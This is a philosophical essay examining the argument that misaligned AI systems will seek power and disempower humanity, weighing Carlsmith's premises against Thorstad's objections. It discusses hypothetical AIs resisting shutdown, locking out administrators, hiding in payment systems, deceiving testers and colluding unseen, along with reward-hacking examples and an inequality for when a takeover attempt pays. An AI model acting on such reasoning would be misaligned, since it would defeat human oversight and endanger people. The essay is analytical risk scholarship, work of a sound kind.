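Defenders point to several ways developers could end up with severely misaligned agents. One is reward mis-specification. Developers cannot write down everything they care about, so during training they reward an agent for something simpler, which it may achieve without doing what they want. Stuart Russell imagines people asking a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and the system giving every living person tumours in order to run more trials. Real examples exist on a much smaller scale. Researchers rewarded one agent for minimising the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. Other researchers wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it according to the height of the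 red brick's top. It learned to turn the red brick on its end.

Goal misgeneralization can happen even when the reward is correct. An agent may do well in training because it learned a goal that matches the intended one there, then do badly in a new situation where the two goals differ. One agent learned to open chests with keys but also developed the goal of collecting keys. When there were many keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful. It chopped as fast as it could, which led to deforestation in new environments.

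Developers may also fail to notice that an agent has the wrong goals. Advanced systems are hard to interpret, and an agent whose goals people would object to has an incentive to conceal them.

Thorstad accepts that some mis-specification and misgeneralization will occur and escape detection, but he doubts that either will be severe enough to support Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. He argues that no known case of misgeneralization comes close to the required severity, and that many of the examples depend on very simple systems. He is right that the examples show how misgeneralization can happen but not how severe it can be. But an agent in a game about keys could not have disempowered anyone, however bad its goals, so the modest harm in these cases is weak evidence that more capable agents would also do only modest harm.

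### Understanding a norm and acting on it

Thorstad's main objection is that language models understand people too well to make mistakes of this kind. A system whose developers hard-coded a simple instruction might pursue it regardless of the consequences, but a language model has learned a lot about what people mean and what they consider wrong. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would infect all living humans with tumours to speed up its research, it refused and gave moral reasons. It also rejected the idea of collecting keys without opening any chests.

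This is a good objection to stories in which an AI causes disaster by taking an instruction too literally. It is weaker evidence about what an AI agent would do if it could gain a great deal by acting badly. GPT-4o was answering a hypothetical question, with no laboratory, no patients and nothing to gain. A person can explain why fraud is wrong and still commit it, and successful fraud requires a good understanding of what other people expect.

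Thorstad himself separated moral understanding from moral motivation in 2024. On understanding, he cited evidence that existing systems can reproduce a wide range of humanlike moral judgements. On motivation, he allowed that superintelligent agents might be unmoved by the reasons against disempowering humanity, but insisted that defenders must argue for this rather than assume it. He also objected that many arguments rely on AI agents being wise enough to overcome humanity yet too foolish to represent and respond to the reasons against doing so. However, an agent can represent a reason without responding to it, and if the orthogonality thesis is true, intelligence guarantees only the ability to represent it.

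Critics and defenders had much the same exchange in an online discussion of Dung's paper, *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*. One critic argued that GPT-4 not only understands requests but generally carries them out as the user intended, which is "an action, not a belief". A defender replied that nobody had ever doubted that a sufficiently intelligent AI could understand human values, and that the question was whether developers could get it to share them. The defender conceded that GPT-4 typically does what its users intend, but expected AI systems to stop doing so once they were powerful enough to earn more approval by deceiving the people who rate their answers.

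The critic's evidence is better than an answer to a hypothetical question because it concerns behaviour. But in the situations observed, the system has little to gain by departing from the user's intention, so we can infer little about how it would compare *g* with *d* when *g* is large. The defender's prediction has a similar weakness, since deceiving a rater is very different from disempowering humanity.

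Good understanding may also fail to help with misgeneralization. An agent that has picked up an unintended goal in training could hide it better if it knows exactly what its developers want. Thorstad's objection does not rule this out, though he can fairly reply that a possibility is not a reason to expect catastrophe. To pass the plausibility test, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit needs evidence that training will produce agents that care too little about what happens to people, compared with what they could gain by taking control.

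### How strong the claim has to be

Because of the phrase "if successful", Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is a claim about how far agents will go and does not predict that they will succeed. An AI that made a hopeless attempt to take over the world would satisfy it. To pass the sufficiency test, the claim therefore needs a further premise about success, and Carlsmith's fifth premise includes one. Thorstad puts resistance to shutdown at this stage of the argument, as an answer to the objection that people could switch a dangerous system off.

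The same phrase also requires a defender of Catastrophic Goal Pursuit to explain why AI systems gaining the amount of power in question would leave people without any. Bales observes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that most discussion of AI takeover has tried to establish that AI systems might seize vast amounts of power, and that this is not enough to show that humans would be disempowered.

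Thorstad's definition of the claim requires only that agents pursue something to a degree that would lead to human disempowerment. In this respect it is weaker than his later summary, that artificial agents are likely to pursue human disempowerment. An AI that turns everything into paperclips would satisfy the definition without wanting to rule, just as people have driven many animals out of their habitats because they wanted the land. Thorstad contrasts agents that pursue disempowerment with ordinary people, who don't want to dominate the world, but this is little comfort unless AI systems also care enough about the side effects of getting what they want.

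In other respects the claim is stronger than it needs to be. If each agent must pursue power to a catastrophic degree, the claim leaves out cases in which many systems each take a limited amount and together take nearly everything. Carlsmith's fifth premise allows for such cases because it concerns the total effect. Thorstad's claim about what agents will pursue also includes the judgement that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Philosophers who would welcome wiser successors replacing humanity would have to reject Catastrophic Goal Pursuit even if they agreed with every prediction about how AI systems will behave, so it is clearer to leave that judgement to Carlsmith's sixth premise.

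Setting aside how many systems it covers, a premise of the right strength would be that AI systems will pursue some means to their goals so far that, if they succeeded, their combined effect would permanently disempower nearly everyone. Together with a premise about success, this passes the sufficiency test. The usefulness of power and the existence of some misalignment are not enough for it to pass the plausibility test. A defender also has to show that the systems people deploy would gain more, as measured by their own goals, from going that far than from stopping short.

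## Fixing the inputs and the size of the harm

Besides the kind of power and how far an AI will go for it, the power-seeking premise has to specify the inputs on which the AI seeks power and how much harm results. Carlsmith does this with a series of definitions and a rough threshold for the damage.

### From unintended behaviour to PS-alignment

The starting point is behaviour that a system's designers did not intend. Carlsmith leaves this notion vague, but assumes that it generally includes lying, stealing money, harming humans and resisting shutdown through the proper channels. Designers can intend behaviour without foreseeing it in detail. Nobody predicted every move of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, but its designers did intend it to play well. Designers might also deploy a system despite thinking it may well seek power against their wishes. Carlsmith counts that power-seeking as unintended,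 so it still falls under the premise even though the designers foresaw the risk.

Misaligned behaviour is unintended behaviour that arises from problems with the system's objectives. If a system designed to make money on the stock market loses money because it wrongly predicted that a share would rise, its behaviour is unintended but not misaligned, because its objective was the one its designers intended. Misaligned behaviour is more like an employee stealing from the company than giving a bad presentation. Carlsmith admits he has no rigorous way to tell when the objectives are at fault.

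Misaligned power-seeking is narrower still. It means active efforts to gain or keep power in ways the designers did not intend, because of problems with the system's objectives. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that runs an electrical grid for two towns and, in certain storms, sends electricity only to town A. Its objectives are faulty and people in town B may suffer badly, but it isn't seeking power. It would be seeking power if it hacked into other computers to help it supply town A, or resisted engineers who tried to take it off the grid.

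The last step is to specify the inputs. An input is information that reaches the system through the channels its designers intended, such as the text a user types to a language model. Tampering with the model's internal numbers does not count, just as a soldier can be loyal without being able to withstand brain surgery. Carlsmith then sets two standards, in which "PS" stands for power-seeking:

- A system is fully PS-aligned if it does not engage in misaligned power-seeking on any input compatible with the basic physical conditions of our universe.
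- A system is practically PS-aligned if it does not engage in misaligned power-seeking on any input it will in fact receive.

The full standard covers some very odd inputs. A nuclear bomb, a large asteroid and a bolt of lightning could all hit the same bridge in Indiana in the same millisecond, so a fully PS-aligned system must not respond to news of this by seeking power in unintended ways. Otherwise the standard is fairly modest. A cleaning robot can meet it without sharing its owner's politics, and a system can meet it by shutting itself down whenever it receives an input its designers didn't plan for. The standard also applies only to the system as it is, so it doesn't cover what the system would do if it became all-powerful.

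Neither standard guarantees a good result. A fully PS-aligned system can still cause a disaster by mistake, or help its designers seize a country if they built it for that purpose.

An AI agent that orders supplies for a group of hospitals could be practically PS-aligned without being fully PS-aligned. Suppose its training has left it caring too much about full shelves. If it ever received an administrator's password along with a notice that the hospitals were about to replace it, it would lock the administrators out and keep ordering. It is therefore not fully PS-aligned. But the hospitals never put passwords in anything the agent can read, so it only ever places sensible orders, which makes it practically PS-aligned. If a careless employee were going to paste a password into an order form just before the agent's replacement, the agent would fail the practical standard too, with exactly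 the same objectives.

### The gap in the instrumental convergence claim

Carlsmith's version of instrumental convergence is more specific than Bostrom's. He claims, in close paraphrase, that if an APS system is not fully aligned, and some of its misaligned behaviour involves planning with strategic awareness towards problematic objectives, then "in general and by default" we should expect that it is not fully PS-aligned either. Here "fully aligned" means meeting the full standard for every kind of misaligned behaviour. The claim therefore covers only systems that already misbehave in a particular way, and it allows exceptions.

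Carlsmith describes one such exception, in which a more sophisticated grid AI plans strategically to favour town A but never considers plans that involve seeking power, perhaps because training discouraged it from looking for them. He thinks this would be hard to arrange, because the AI would have to keep overlooking helpful plans that it was able to recognise. People seldom consider murder as a way to get what they want, but he points out that murder seldom serves their objectives anyway. He expects they would consider it much more often if it regularly did.

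Suppose we accept the claim. Let *P* be the set of physically possible inputs on which a particular system would engage in misaligned power-seeking, and let *R* be the set of inputs it will receive. The two standards are then:

- full PS-alignment: *P* is empty;
- practical PS-alignment: *P* and *R* have no members in common.

According to Carlsmith's instrumental convergence claim, *P* is not empty. But his third premise is about the inputs that systems would encounter if deployed, and his fourth is about the inputs to which they will be exposed. Both premises require *P* and *R* to overlap, which doesn't follow from *P* having members. For example, the hospital agent satisfies the convergence claim but never seeks power.

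Carlsmith later conceded the point in a reply to critics, including Thorstad. He said that the discussion of instrumental convergence was one of the weakest parts of his report, and that it argued only from misaligned behaviour on some inputs to misaligned power-seeking on some inputs. He still considers that claim reasonable, but said that extending it to the inputs a system will actually receive requires assessing how hard it is to control the system's objectives, capabilities and circumstances well enough that problematic power-seeking is not its best option. His report discusses this, but he described the discussion as more a catalogue of challenges than a direct argument.

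A less obvious weakness of the convergence claim is that it relies on a prediction that a system will seek power by default if it is pursuing problematic objectives, power would help, and it is in a position to recognise this. Carlsmith says he tried to build the validity of such predictions into his definitions of planning and strategic awareness. This protects the claim but makes the definitions harder to satisfy. Anyone who applies the claim to a real system must show that the system plans in this demanding sense, not just that it can write a good plan when asked.

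### What would close the gap

Carlsmith divides preventing misaligned power-seeking into two tasks. Designers have to give the system objectives that do not lead to such power-seeking on some set of inputs *X*. They and other decision-makers then have to keep the inputs the system receives within *X*. The larger *X* is, the less the second task matters, and with full PS-alignment it is unnecessary. A defender of the premise has to show that people will fail at this combined task for at least some of the systems they deploy.

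Goal misgeneralization is one way to fall short at the first task. A system may behave well on every training input and badly elsewhere, like the agent that collected keys and ignored the chests, so that *X* turns out smaller than the designers thought. Thorstad replies that such errors become less likely and narrower in range as systems become more capable and train in more varied environments, much as they do in humans. That is a reason to expect *X* to grow, but people also give more capable systems more varied work, so *R* grows too, and the argument depends on which grows faster.

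Designers can also try to shrink *P* directly. An AI whose goals extend only a few minutes ahead has little use for power that takes months to acquire. An AI skilled at one kind of scientific research but not at hacking or persuasion will find power harder to get. Carlsmith thinks short-term objectives might well help, but he expects demand for systems that run factories and companies over long periods. The time horizon that is "short enough to be safe" may also shrink as systems learn to do more in less time.

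Finally, people can control a system's circumstances by limiting its options or its incentives. Carlsmith compares this to hiring a contractor, Bob, who wants money for himself. The employer does not give Bob access to the company's bank account, which removes an option, and the law gives him a reason not to steal. Bob can be a good contractor without caring about his employer's finances. But if he were better at hacking or avoiding detection, the same precautions might fail, so controls on AI systems must improve as the systems become more capable.

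A defender could argue from the scale of deployment instead. Suppose that each input has a one-in-a-million chance of falling in *P*, independently of the others. Over ten million inputs, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000 ≈ 0.99995

On these invented figures, even a tiny *P* is almost certain to overlap with *R*, but this result depends mostly on the assumption of independence. If the agent seeks power only when it sees an administrator's password, and the hospitals reliably keep passwords away from it, then ten million more orders will not make it seek power. The defender therefore needs to explain which inputs are dangerous and why people will fail to exclude them. They might fail because malicious users search for such inputs, or because the agent's own actions affect what it sees next. For example, the agent might find a password by looking for one.

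### Damage and power

Premise 4 adds to the practical standard a requirement that the power-seeking be "high-impact". Carlsmith's threshold for this is more than $1 trillion of damage in 2021 dollars, which he puts at about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina. The figure is a total, so one disaster could reach it, as could a thousand separate incidents that each did slightly more than $1 billion of damage. He introduces it with the word "say", so it illustrates the scale he has in mind and is not a precise boundary.

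Damage is a poor measure of power, because an AI can cause great damage without gaining power, and can gain power without causing much damage. For example, the grid AI might control a whole country's electricity and, during a winter storm, block every attempt to switch it off so that it can keep supplying its favoured towns. Factories and hospitals would lose electricity for a week, and the damage would pass a trillion dollars. Engineers would then cut the AI's connections by hand, leaving it with less power than it had before. This would satisfy premise 4, because the AI resisted people in order to keep control, but it would bring AI systems no closer to disempowering humanity.

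An AI might copy itself onto computers in twenty countries, gain administrator access to the banks' payment systems, and then wait. Nobody would have lost any money, so its actions would not count as significant by the trillion-dollar marker. Yet this AI would be much better placed to disempower people than the grid AI was.

Carlsmith recognizes this difficulty. He decided against defining his subject as "catastrophic" behaviour partly because some catastrophes do not escalate in the way power-seeking can, and partly because dangerous power-seeking need not be catastrophic on its own, especially before deployment or when no single AI is dominant. The dollar figure reintroduces some of the same problem. This matters less for the argument as a whole, since a takeover that began quietly would presumably do more than a trillion dollars of damage by the time it had disempowered nearly everyone.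 But if an AI seized wealth without destroying any, this would be true only if "damage" includes what people lose when someone else takes their wealth, and an exact statement should be explicit about this. Anyone who expects serious power-seeking to show up as damage could also miss the AI in the payment systems.

Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions* contains a definition tied to power. In it, Ben Garfinkel reviews a draft of Carlsmith's report and Carlsmith responds. Garfinkel found instrumental convergence and its significance the least convincing part of the argument. In summarising the rest, he uses the term "misaligned power-granting action" for an action that has a good chance of giving an AI agent substantial power over some humans and strongly conflicts with what its designers or users want. This definition covers the quiet AI and excludes damage that gains the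 AI nothing.

This definition has drawbacks too. It does not require that the AI act in order to gain power, so an AI could meet it by accident. "Some humans" also sets a low bar. Carlsmith credits Garfinkel with the example of a robot police officer that pins down the wrong person but otherwise does as people tell it. The robot has substantial power over that person for a few minutes, but humanity is in no danger. Like any claim about power over people, a better marker for premise 5 should specify whom the AI gains power over and in what respects. It should also specify whether those people can take the power back. Such a marker would be harder to apply than a dollar figure, but it would measure AI power over people, which has to grow for premise 5 to hold.

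### Reasons to doubt premise 4

Carlsmith gives premise 4 only a rough probability, and offers several reasons why it might be false even if the earlier premises are true. He expects a good number of "warning shots", meaning smaller failures that alert people to the danger, before any failure on the scale of a trillion dollars. For the premise to hold, people would then have to respond inadequately to them. Warning shots help if people notice them and fix the underlying problem, but the AI in the payment systems gives none until it acts. Garfinkel, in his answers to Open Philanthropy, also worries that people may change their methods in ways that deal with past disasters but do little to prevent the next generation of systems from causing new ones. How developers respond to real incidents is therefore better evidence of whether the premise is true than the fact that incidents occur.

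Another of Carlsmith's reasons is that the systems in question may have limited capabilities or care only about the near future, which would limit the damage. This is a good reason to doubt that any one failure will be enormous, but a weaker reason to doubt that the total harm from many failures will be. These limits may also not last, because developers are trying to make systems more capable and customers want them to handle longer tasks.

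He also points out that failures on this scale would be major mistakes, which companies and governments have strong incentives to avoid. But a developer that expects large profits may not bear most of the harm if things go wrong. And the more groups decide independently whether to use a risky system, the more likely it is that at least one of them will misjudge the risk or accept it.

Carlsmith expects ordinary testing before deployment to reveal many problems, unless a system actively and successfully deceives its testers. A test can show that an input lies in *P*, but passing a test rules out only the inputs tested. A system that wanted to be deployed would also have a reason to behave well whenever it thought someone was testing it. Carlsmith regards this as fairly specific behaviour. The system would have to care about what happens after deployment, stand to gain enough from it, and escape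 detection by people looking for exactly this behaviour.

He rightly makes the point about testing mainly under premise 3. That premise already assumes that the dangerous systems will look attractive enough to deploy, and few of them would if tests reliably exposed them. Someone who gives premise 3 a lower probability because of testing should not lower premise 4 for the same reason, since premise 4 assumes that premise 3 is true. Testing should lower premise 4 only to the extent that it can still help after that, such as by catching a dangerous system that looked attractive at first or limiting its use to inputs on which it is safe.

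## How many systems must seek power

The sentence "AI systems will seek power" has no quantifier, such as "all", "most" or "some", so it does not specify how many systems it covers. Similarly, "dogs bite" may mean that most dogs bite, or only that enough do for postmen to be careful, and the two claims need different evidence. Arguments about AI contain at least six readings of the missing quantifier.

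### Six readings

- **Most possible goals.** Tarsney explains the informal idea of a convergent instrumental goal as one that most final goals make it rational to pursue. A rational agent with randomly generated final goals would then be more likely than not to pursue it.
- **Most systems that training would produce.** Cold Takes' *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* describes an imagined AI called Alex that understands its own training very well. While people are in control, its best way to earn reward is to appear safe at all times and secretly manipulate them in some cases. This reading is about the results of a particular kind of training, whatever the range of possible goals.
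- **A wide range of intelligent agents.** Thorstad uses this phrase in Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.
- **Some deployed systems.** This is the wording of Carlsmith's premise 4, and two systems out of a million could satisfy it if they did enough damage.
- **Enough systems in total.** Carlsmith's premise 5 concerns the combined effect of the power-seeking and gives no number of systems.
- **A single dominant system.** Carlsmith takes the term "unipolar scenario" from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* for the case in which one agent comes to dominate the world.

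The phrase "a wide range of agents" describes how varied the agents are without specifying their share of the total, but it is easy to misread as "most agents". For example, a wide range of foods contain peanuts, from sauces to breakfast cereals, but most foods do not.

Evidence for one reading may not support another. Even if most possible goals favour seeking power, we could infer that most trained systems will seek it only if training picked goals more or less at random. Thorstad imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Someone could have these values reversed, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have ended up that way. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, the great majority of ways to assign values to the four options will favour some crime, but he will be hardly any more likely to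 commit one.

The example shows that counting possible goals is not enough, but it doesn't show that training reliably gives AI systems good values, since we know far more about how people turn out than about how superhuman agents would. Tarsney says he has given no argument for treating the goals of actual AI agents as close to random.

### What claims about typical systems are for

A claim about typical systems helps us predict what an agent will do when we don't know its goals. An insurer that knows nothing about a driver can set a price from the accident rate among drivers in general, and rely on that rate less once it sees the driver's record. Similarly, a claim about most agents gives us a starting estimate for an unfamiliar AI, which we should revise as we learn how its developers trained it and how it behaves.

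Such claims also support premise 3, that it will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways. As Thorstad describes the usual defence, it is hard to identify useful goals for which power would not be valuable. Suppose that developers fail to give a system the goals they intended with probability *m*, and that a system with unintended goals seeks power with probability *q*. If the intended goals are safe, the chance that the system seeks power is

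*m* × *q*

If developers miss their target one time in ten (*m* = 10%) and 80% of the misses produce a power-seeker (*q* = 80%), the chance that a system seeks power is 8%. If only 1% of the misses do, the chance is 0.1%, and developers could miss much more often and still keep it low. A claim about typical unintended goals concerns *q* and doesn't settle *m*.

Tarsney uses this kind of reasoning only to argue that developers cannot be extremely confident in a new agent before deployment. He does not conclude that the agent will probably seek power.

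### Does "a wide range" demand too much?

Suppose that people deploy 1,000 highly capable systems and 990 of them never seek power. The other ten, which are very similar to one another, together permanently disempower humanity. Premises 4 and 5 are true here, even though no wide range of agents would be likely to seek power to that extent. Thorstad holds that the argument from power-seeking needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but Carlsmith's version does not. Showing that this wide claim lacks support therefore leaves open whether the narrower claim in premises 4 and 5 has any.

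Thorstad's best reply is that he took the wide claim from the people he criticises. They defend premise 4 by arguing that power is valuable to agents with many different goals. If that defence fails, they can't weaken the claim to "some systems" and stay as confident, because they have lost their reason for expecting even a few systems to seek power. With enough AI systems in the world, perhaps one will devote itself to saving the whales, but an argument that depended on this would need further evidence.

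This is a fair demand, and a defender can try to meet it without returning to the wide claim. An argument about one widely used training method might be enough, because it would cover every system that developers train that way. Many small, separate chances for something to go wrong might also be enough.

### Counting systems and counting models

Small chances add up over many systems just as they do over many inputs. If each of *n* independent systems has the same probability *p* of seeking power, the chance that at least one of them does is

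1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each system independently has a 0.1% chance of seeking power, the chance that at least one of 1,000 systems does so is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. With only five systems, it is 1 − 0.999^5, or about 0.5%. So a defender of the premise who relies on this calculation needs many independent systems.

Systems are independent if learning that one of them seeks power does not change how likely the others are to seek it. Copies of the same model are not independent. They have the same internal numbers, and therefore the same objectives and dispositions, so if one copy would seize an administrator's password whenever it saw one, all the others would too. If 1,000 deployed systems are 200 copies each of five separately trained models, there are five chances, rather than 1,000, for a model to turn out to seek power, and the figure of 0.5% may be much closer to the truth than 63%.

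Copies can still behave differently because they receive different inputs. For example, only a copy of the hospital agent that came across a password would seek power. Suppose that each of the five models has a 1% chance of containing a dangerous flaw, and that each copy of a flawed model has a 10% chance of receiving an input that triggers it. Any given system still has a 0.1% chance of seeking power. But if a model is flawed, at least one of its 200 copies will almost certainly receive such an input, so the chance of at least one power-seeker is about 1 − 0.99^5, or 4.9%.

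| How the 1,000 systems are related | Chance of at least one power-seeker | Likely number of power-seekers if there are any |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 63% | 1 or 2 |
| Five models with 200 copies each, where a flaw shows only on certain inputs | 4.9% | About 20 |
| Five models with 200 copies each, where every copy of a flawed model seeks power | 0.5% | 200 |
| One model with 1,000 copies, where every copy seeks power if any does | 0.1% | 1,000 |

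Every row has an average of one power-seeker. When systems are more similar, power-seekers are less likely to appear at all, but there are more of them when they do. If all 1,000 systems are independent, the chance of ten or more power-seekers is only about one in ten million. With five models whose copies all behave alike, the chance of at least 200 is 0.5%. A large variety of systems is therefore the greater worry if a single power-seeker could cause a catastrophe, but copies are the greater worry if it would take hundreds.

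These probabilities are invented, but there are reasons to expect AI systems to be quite similar. Training a leading model costs far more than running another copy of it, so most organisations will find it cheaper to use an existing model than to train their own. Rival developers also copy each other's successful methods, so even separately trained models may share a flaw. But developers also train models further on different data to suit different jobs, which may change how they behave.

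Carlsmith argues that if alignment turns out to be easy, it will be easy for everyone, so the safety of different systems can be correlated even if developers don't coordinate. But he thinks that once many groups can build APS systems, their beliefs, values and incentives will probably vary a great deal. Groups that spend less on safety might also improve their systems' capabilities faster, so the least cautious groups could end up with the most powerful systems. He notes that similar pressures exist in many industries and don't always lead to disaster.

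### Competing for power

The fewer systems seek power, the more opposition they face. Carlsmith regards the step from seeking power to getting and keeping it as "non-trivial", especially on a large scale. Success depends on the system's abilities and on the opposition it meets, and he expects a world with APS systems to be much better defended than the world of 2021. People may have AI tools that aren't agents, specialised systems with only short-term goals, and agents that behave as intended in at least some settings, all of which could help detect and resist a misbehaving system.

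A system that is better than any individual human at some tasks may still lose to a large organisation with good technology. Carlsmith considers several routes to power and finds obstacles to most of them. An AI that hacks well has to get past the security in place at the time, which other AI systems may have helped to build. Extra computing power would let it run more copies of itself, but many others will want the same chips, and a factory that makes them costs billions of dollars. Manufacturing and some research need buildings, workers and equipment, which are hard to hide.

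A single power-seeker among 1,000 equally capable systems starts with a thousandth of their combined ability, but the other 999 offer no defence against it if they are all doing unrelated work, such as answering customers' emails. If making a system safe takes extra money or reduces its performance, which Carlsmith calls an "alignment tax", people who defend themselves with safe systems will also be at a disadvantage against riskier ones. Anyone arguing for the premise still has to explain why these disadvantages would be large enough for a small minority of systems to win.

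A partial victory would not amount to human disempowerment either. Carlsmith imagines an AI that has made so many backup copies that people could remove them all only by a drastic step such as shutting down the internet. They might compromise by sharing power with it or confining it to a limited domain. He doubts that such an arrangement would last if the AI had long-term goals, because it would still exist and have a reason to keep increasing its power.

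Humanity could also lose its power to many systems, even if no single one ruled the world. Carlsmith compares this to the position of chimpanzees, who have very little power relative to people although no single person or institution governs the planet. AI systems could compete fiercely with one another while leaving humans out entirely. He considers our position "tenuous" if basically all of the most capable APS systems seek power in misaligned ways and those systems drive and control most of the world's scientific, technological and economic growth.

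"Basically all of the most capable" is a much stronger quantifier than the "some" of premise 4. Someone who relies on this route to premise 5 has to defend a claim about most of the leading systems, which concedes part of Thorstad's point. But the claim is about the share of capable systems that seek power, and those systems need not be varied. If nearly all of the most capable systems were copies of three models, flaws in those three models would be enough to make the claim true.

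### Collusion

A minority of systems would be more likely to succeed if they worked together, as many of OpenAI's agents did in an incident in July 2026. Carlsmith suggests that copies of one system may be able to coordinate and share information much more effectively than groups of people. He also thinks systems with fairly different objectives might cooperate against humans.

Similar systems do not necessarily share a purpose, however. If each copy of a model wants the factory it manages to produce as much as possible, two copies will compete for the same steel even though they reason identically. They have no such conflict if each wants to maximize the total output of all factories. People are also very similar, and they often fail to cooperate. A defender who relies on collusion should therefore explain what the systems would jointly gain, how they would communicate without anyone noticing,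 and why none of them would do better by exposing the others.

Collusion would also reduce the warning people get. If flawed systems act separately, some will probably seek power too early and fail. The owners can then withdraw every copy of the model at once, which makes a shared flaw easier to deal with than a thousand different ones. Systems that agreed to wait for a good opportunity would not give people this chance.

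One misaligned AI system's attempt to seek power could set off attempts by others that had never communicated with it. Carlsmith points out that an AI with long-term goals may behave well long after deployment because openly seeking power is not yet worth the risk. The risk may become worth taking if other misaligned systems disrupt society badly enough. But a serious attempt could also lead to product recalls, new laws and international bans, as he notes. The outcome would therefore depend partly on whether people responded before more systems joined in.

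### A single dominant system

If one AI is far ahead of every other, the number of systems that seek power matters much less than whether that one does. A claim about typical agents is directly relevant here because it gives us a starting estimate for an agent whose goals we don't know. Tarsney remarks that a 50/50 chance of power-seeking tendencies in the first superintelligent agent would be "more than enough to worry about".

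Dominance may also make an agent more likely to seek power. Tarsney argues that instrumental convergence is a better guide to behaviour when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome it likes. In a world of many strong agents, such as ours today, even the most powerful cannot hope for that. Trying to gain power there is usually dangerous and rules out some attractive options, such as a quiet private life. The usefulness of power for most goals may then be rather weak evidence about what an agent will do. Tarsney would therefore most like to know how likely an agent is to seek power when its chance of success is limited and the consequences of failure would be severe.

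The single-system version must also assume that one system will get far ahead of the others. Carlsmith's argument does not need this assumption, and he denies that the level of risk depends on whether one system comes to dominate. But without it, a defender has to show that the power-seekers will make up a large enough share of the most capable systems, or cooperate well enough, to prevail over everyone else.

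## Stating the conditions under which an AI would try to take power

The last choice in stating the power-seeking premise is which agents it covers. An author can describe what would lead an AI system to seek power and predict power-seeking only in systems that fit the description, rather than in AI systems generally. Carlsmith took this approach in July 2024 in *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, which concentrates on AIs that try to take over the world. In February 2025 he restated the conditions in *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* to cover what he calls "rogue" behaviour.

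### Rogue behaviour

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith counts an AI as having "gone rogue" when it seeks power in certain ways and neither its user nor its designer intended it to. His examples include resisting shutdown, misrepresenting its abilities or motives, manipulating its training, ignoring instructions, trying to escape from the computers it runs on, seeking unauthorised resources, and harming people to gain or keep power.

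His 2021 definition of misaligned behaviour also required that the system's objectives be at fault, which is hard to establish. The new definition requires only a judgement about what people intended. It also takes account of the user, so an AI that breaks into a rival company's computers on its user's instructions has not gone rogue, however much harm it does.

These examples include both ignoring an instruction and committing violence, so anyone who predicts that an AI will go rogue should specify how. An AI might have good reason to hide a mistake from its user but no reason to attempt a takeover. Carlsmith uses "loss of control" for the extreme case, in which rogue AIs become the dominant actors on the planet and people are sidelined or dead. He excludes power that people hand over voluntarily, but handing it over can make it easier for an AI to go rogue later. An AI that does most of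 a laboratory's security work is well placed to sabotage that work, and one that runs the police could use them to coerce people.

### Conditions on planning and goals

In the central case, according to Carlsmith, an AI that goes rogue meets four conditions on its agency:

- It can search for plans, choose between them and carry them out.
- Planning actually drives its behaviour in the case at hand, which takes more than the ability to write a plan.
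- It sticks to its plan for long enough. People often fail this condition, for example when they resolve to go to the gym every day.
- The plans it considers include one for going rogue, so it must know enough about the world to recognise the routes to power and what power would bring.

Failing the last condition can be harmless when the AI would have rejected a plan to seek power anyway. Someone whose friend asks for a coffee doesn't consider taking over the world to make sure of getting it, and would reject the idea if it came up. Carlsmith is more worried about relying on oversights like that of the grid AI, which never considered seeking power even though power would have helped it.

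The AI's goals must meet two conditions. The AI must care at least a little about causing some outcome in the world, since otherwise power would be of no use to it. It must also care about what happens over a period long enough to gain power and use it.

Carlsmith sets aside AIs that come to value power for its own sake, perhaps because training repeatedly rewarded them for acquiring it. He regards this as a real possibility, but someone who relied on it would need evidence about what training leads AIs to value, because the usefulness of power for other goals would no longer support the argument.

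### The incentive condition

An AI that meets all of these conditions would try to take power only if it also preferred going rogue. Carlsmith compares the AI's best rogue option with its best alternative. His example is an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, but she would then have to move abroad and live under a false identity. Her decision depends on how much she wants the money on those terms, how much she objects to lying and stealing, how much she fears failure, and how happy she is with her current job and salary.

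A simple inequality captures most of this. An attempt to take power pays, by the agent's own lights, if

*pT* + (1 − *p*)*F* − *c* > *N*

where

- *p* is the agent's estimate of its chance of success;
- *T* is the value it places on the power it would have if it succeeded, which Carlsmith calls its ambition;
- *F* is the value it places on the result of a failed attempt;
- *c* is its aversion to what it would have to do along the way, which he calls inhibition;
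- *N* is the value of its best option that does not involve taking power.

This simplifies Carlsmith's account. He gives no formula and does not assume that an AI strictly maximises expected value. The inequality also counts all of *c* whether or not the attempt succeeds, whereas he defines inhibition by what the agent would have to do to succeed. Finally, it treats the agent's attitudes as separate quantities, but he notes that a person might reject an option because choosing it over the alternatives would be greedy, which is a judgement about all the options together.

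Setting *T* at 1 and *F* at 0 puts everything on a scale that runs from a failed attempt to a successful one. The attempt then pays if *p* > *N* + *c*, which gives the following results:

| The agent | *N* | *c* | An attempt pays if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content, with no scruples | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Discontented, with no scruples | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Discontented, with strong scruples | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
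| Fairly content, with strong scruples | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.1, so it never pays |

An agent also needs a higher chance of success to try to take power if it considers failure worse. If *F* were −1 for the discontented agent without scruples, it would need a chance above (0.3 + 1) / 2 = 0.65 instead of 0.3.

### Why useful power is not enough

Saying that power would be useful to an agent roughly means that *T* is greater than *N*. This is true of every agent in the table, including the one that would never try to take power.

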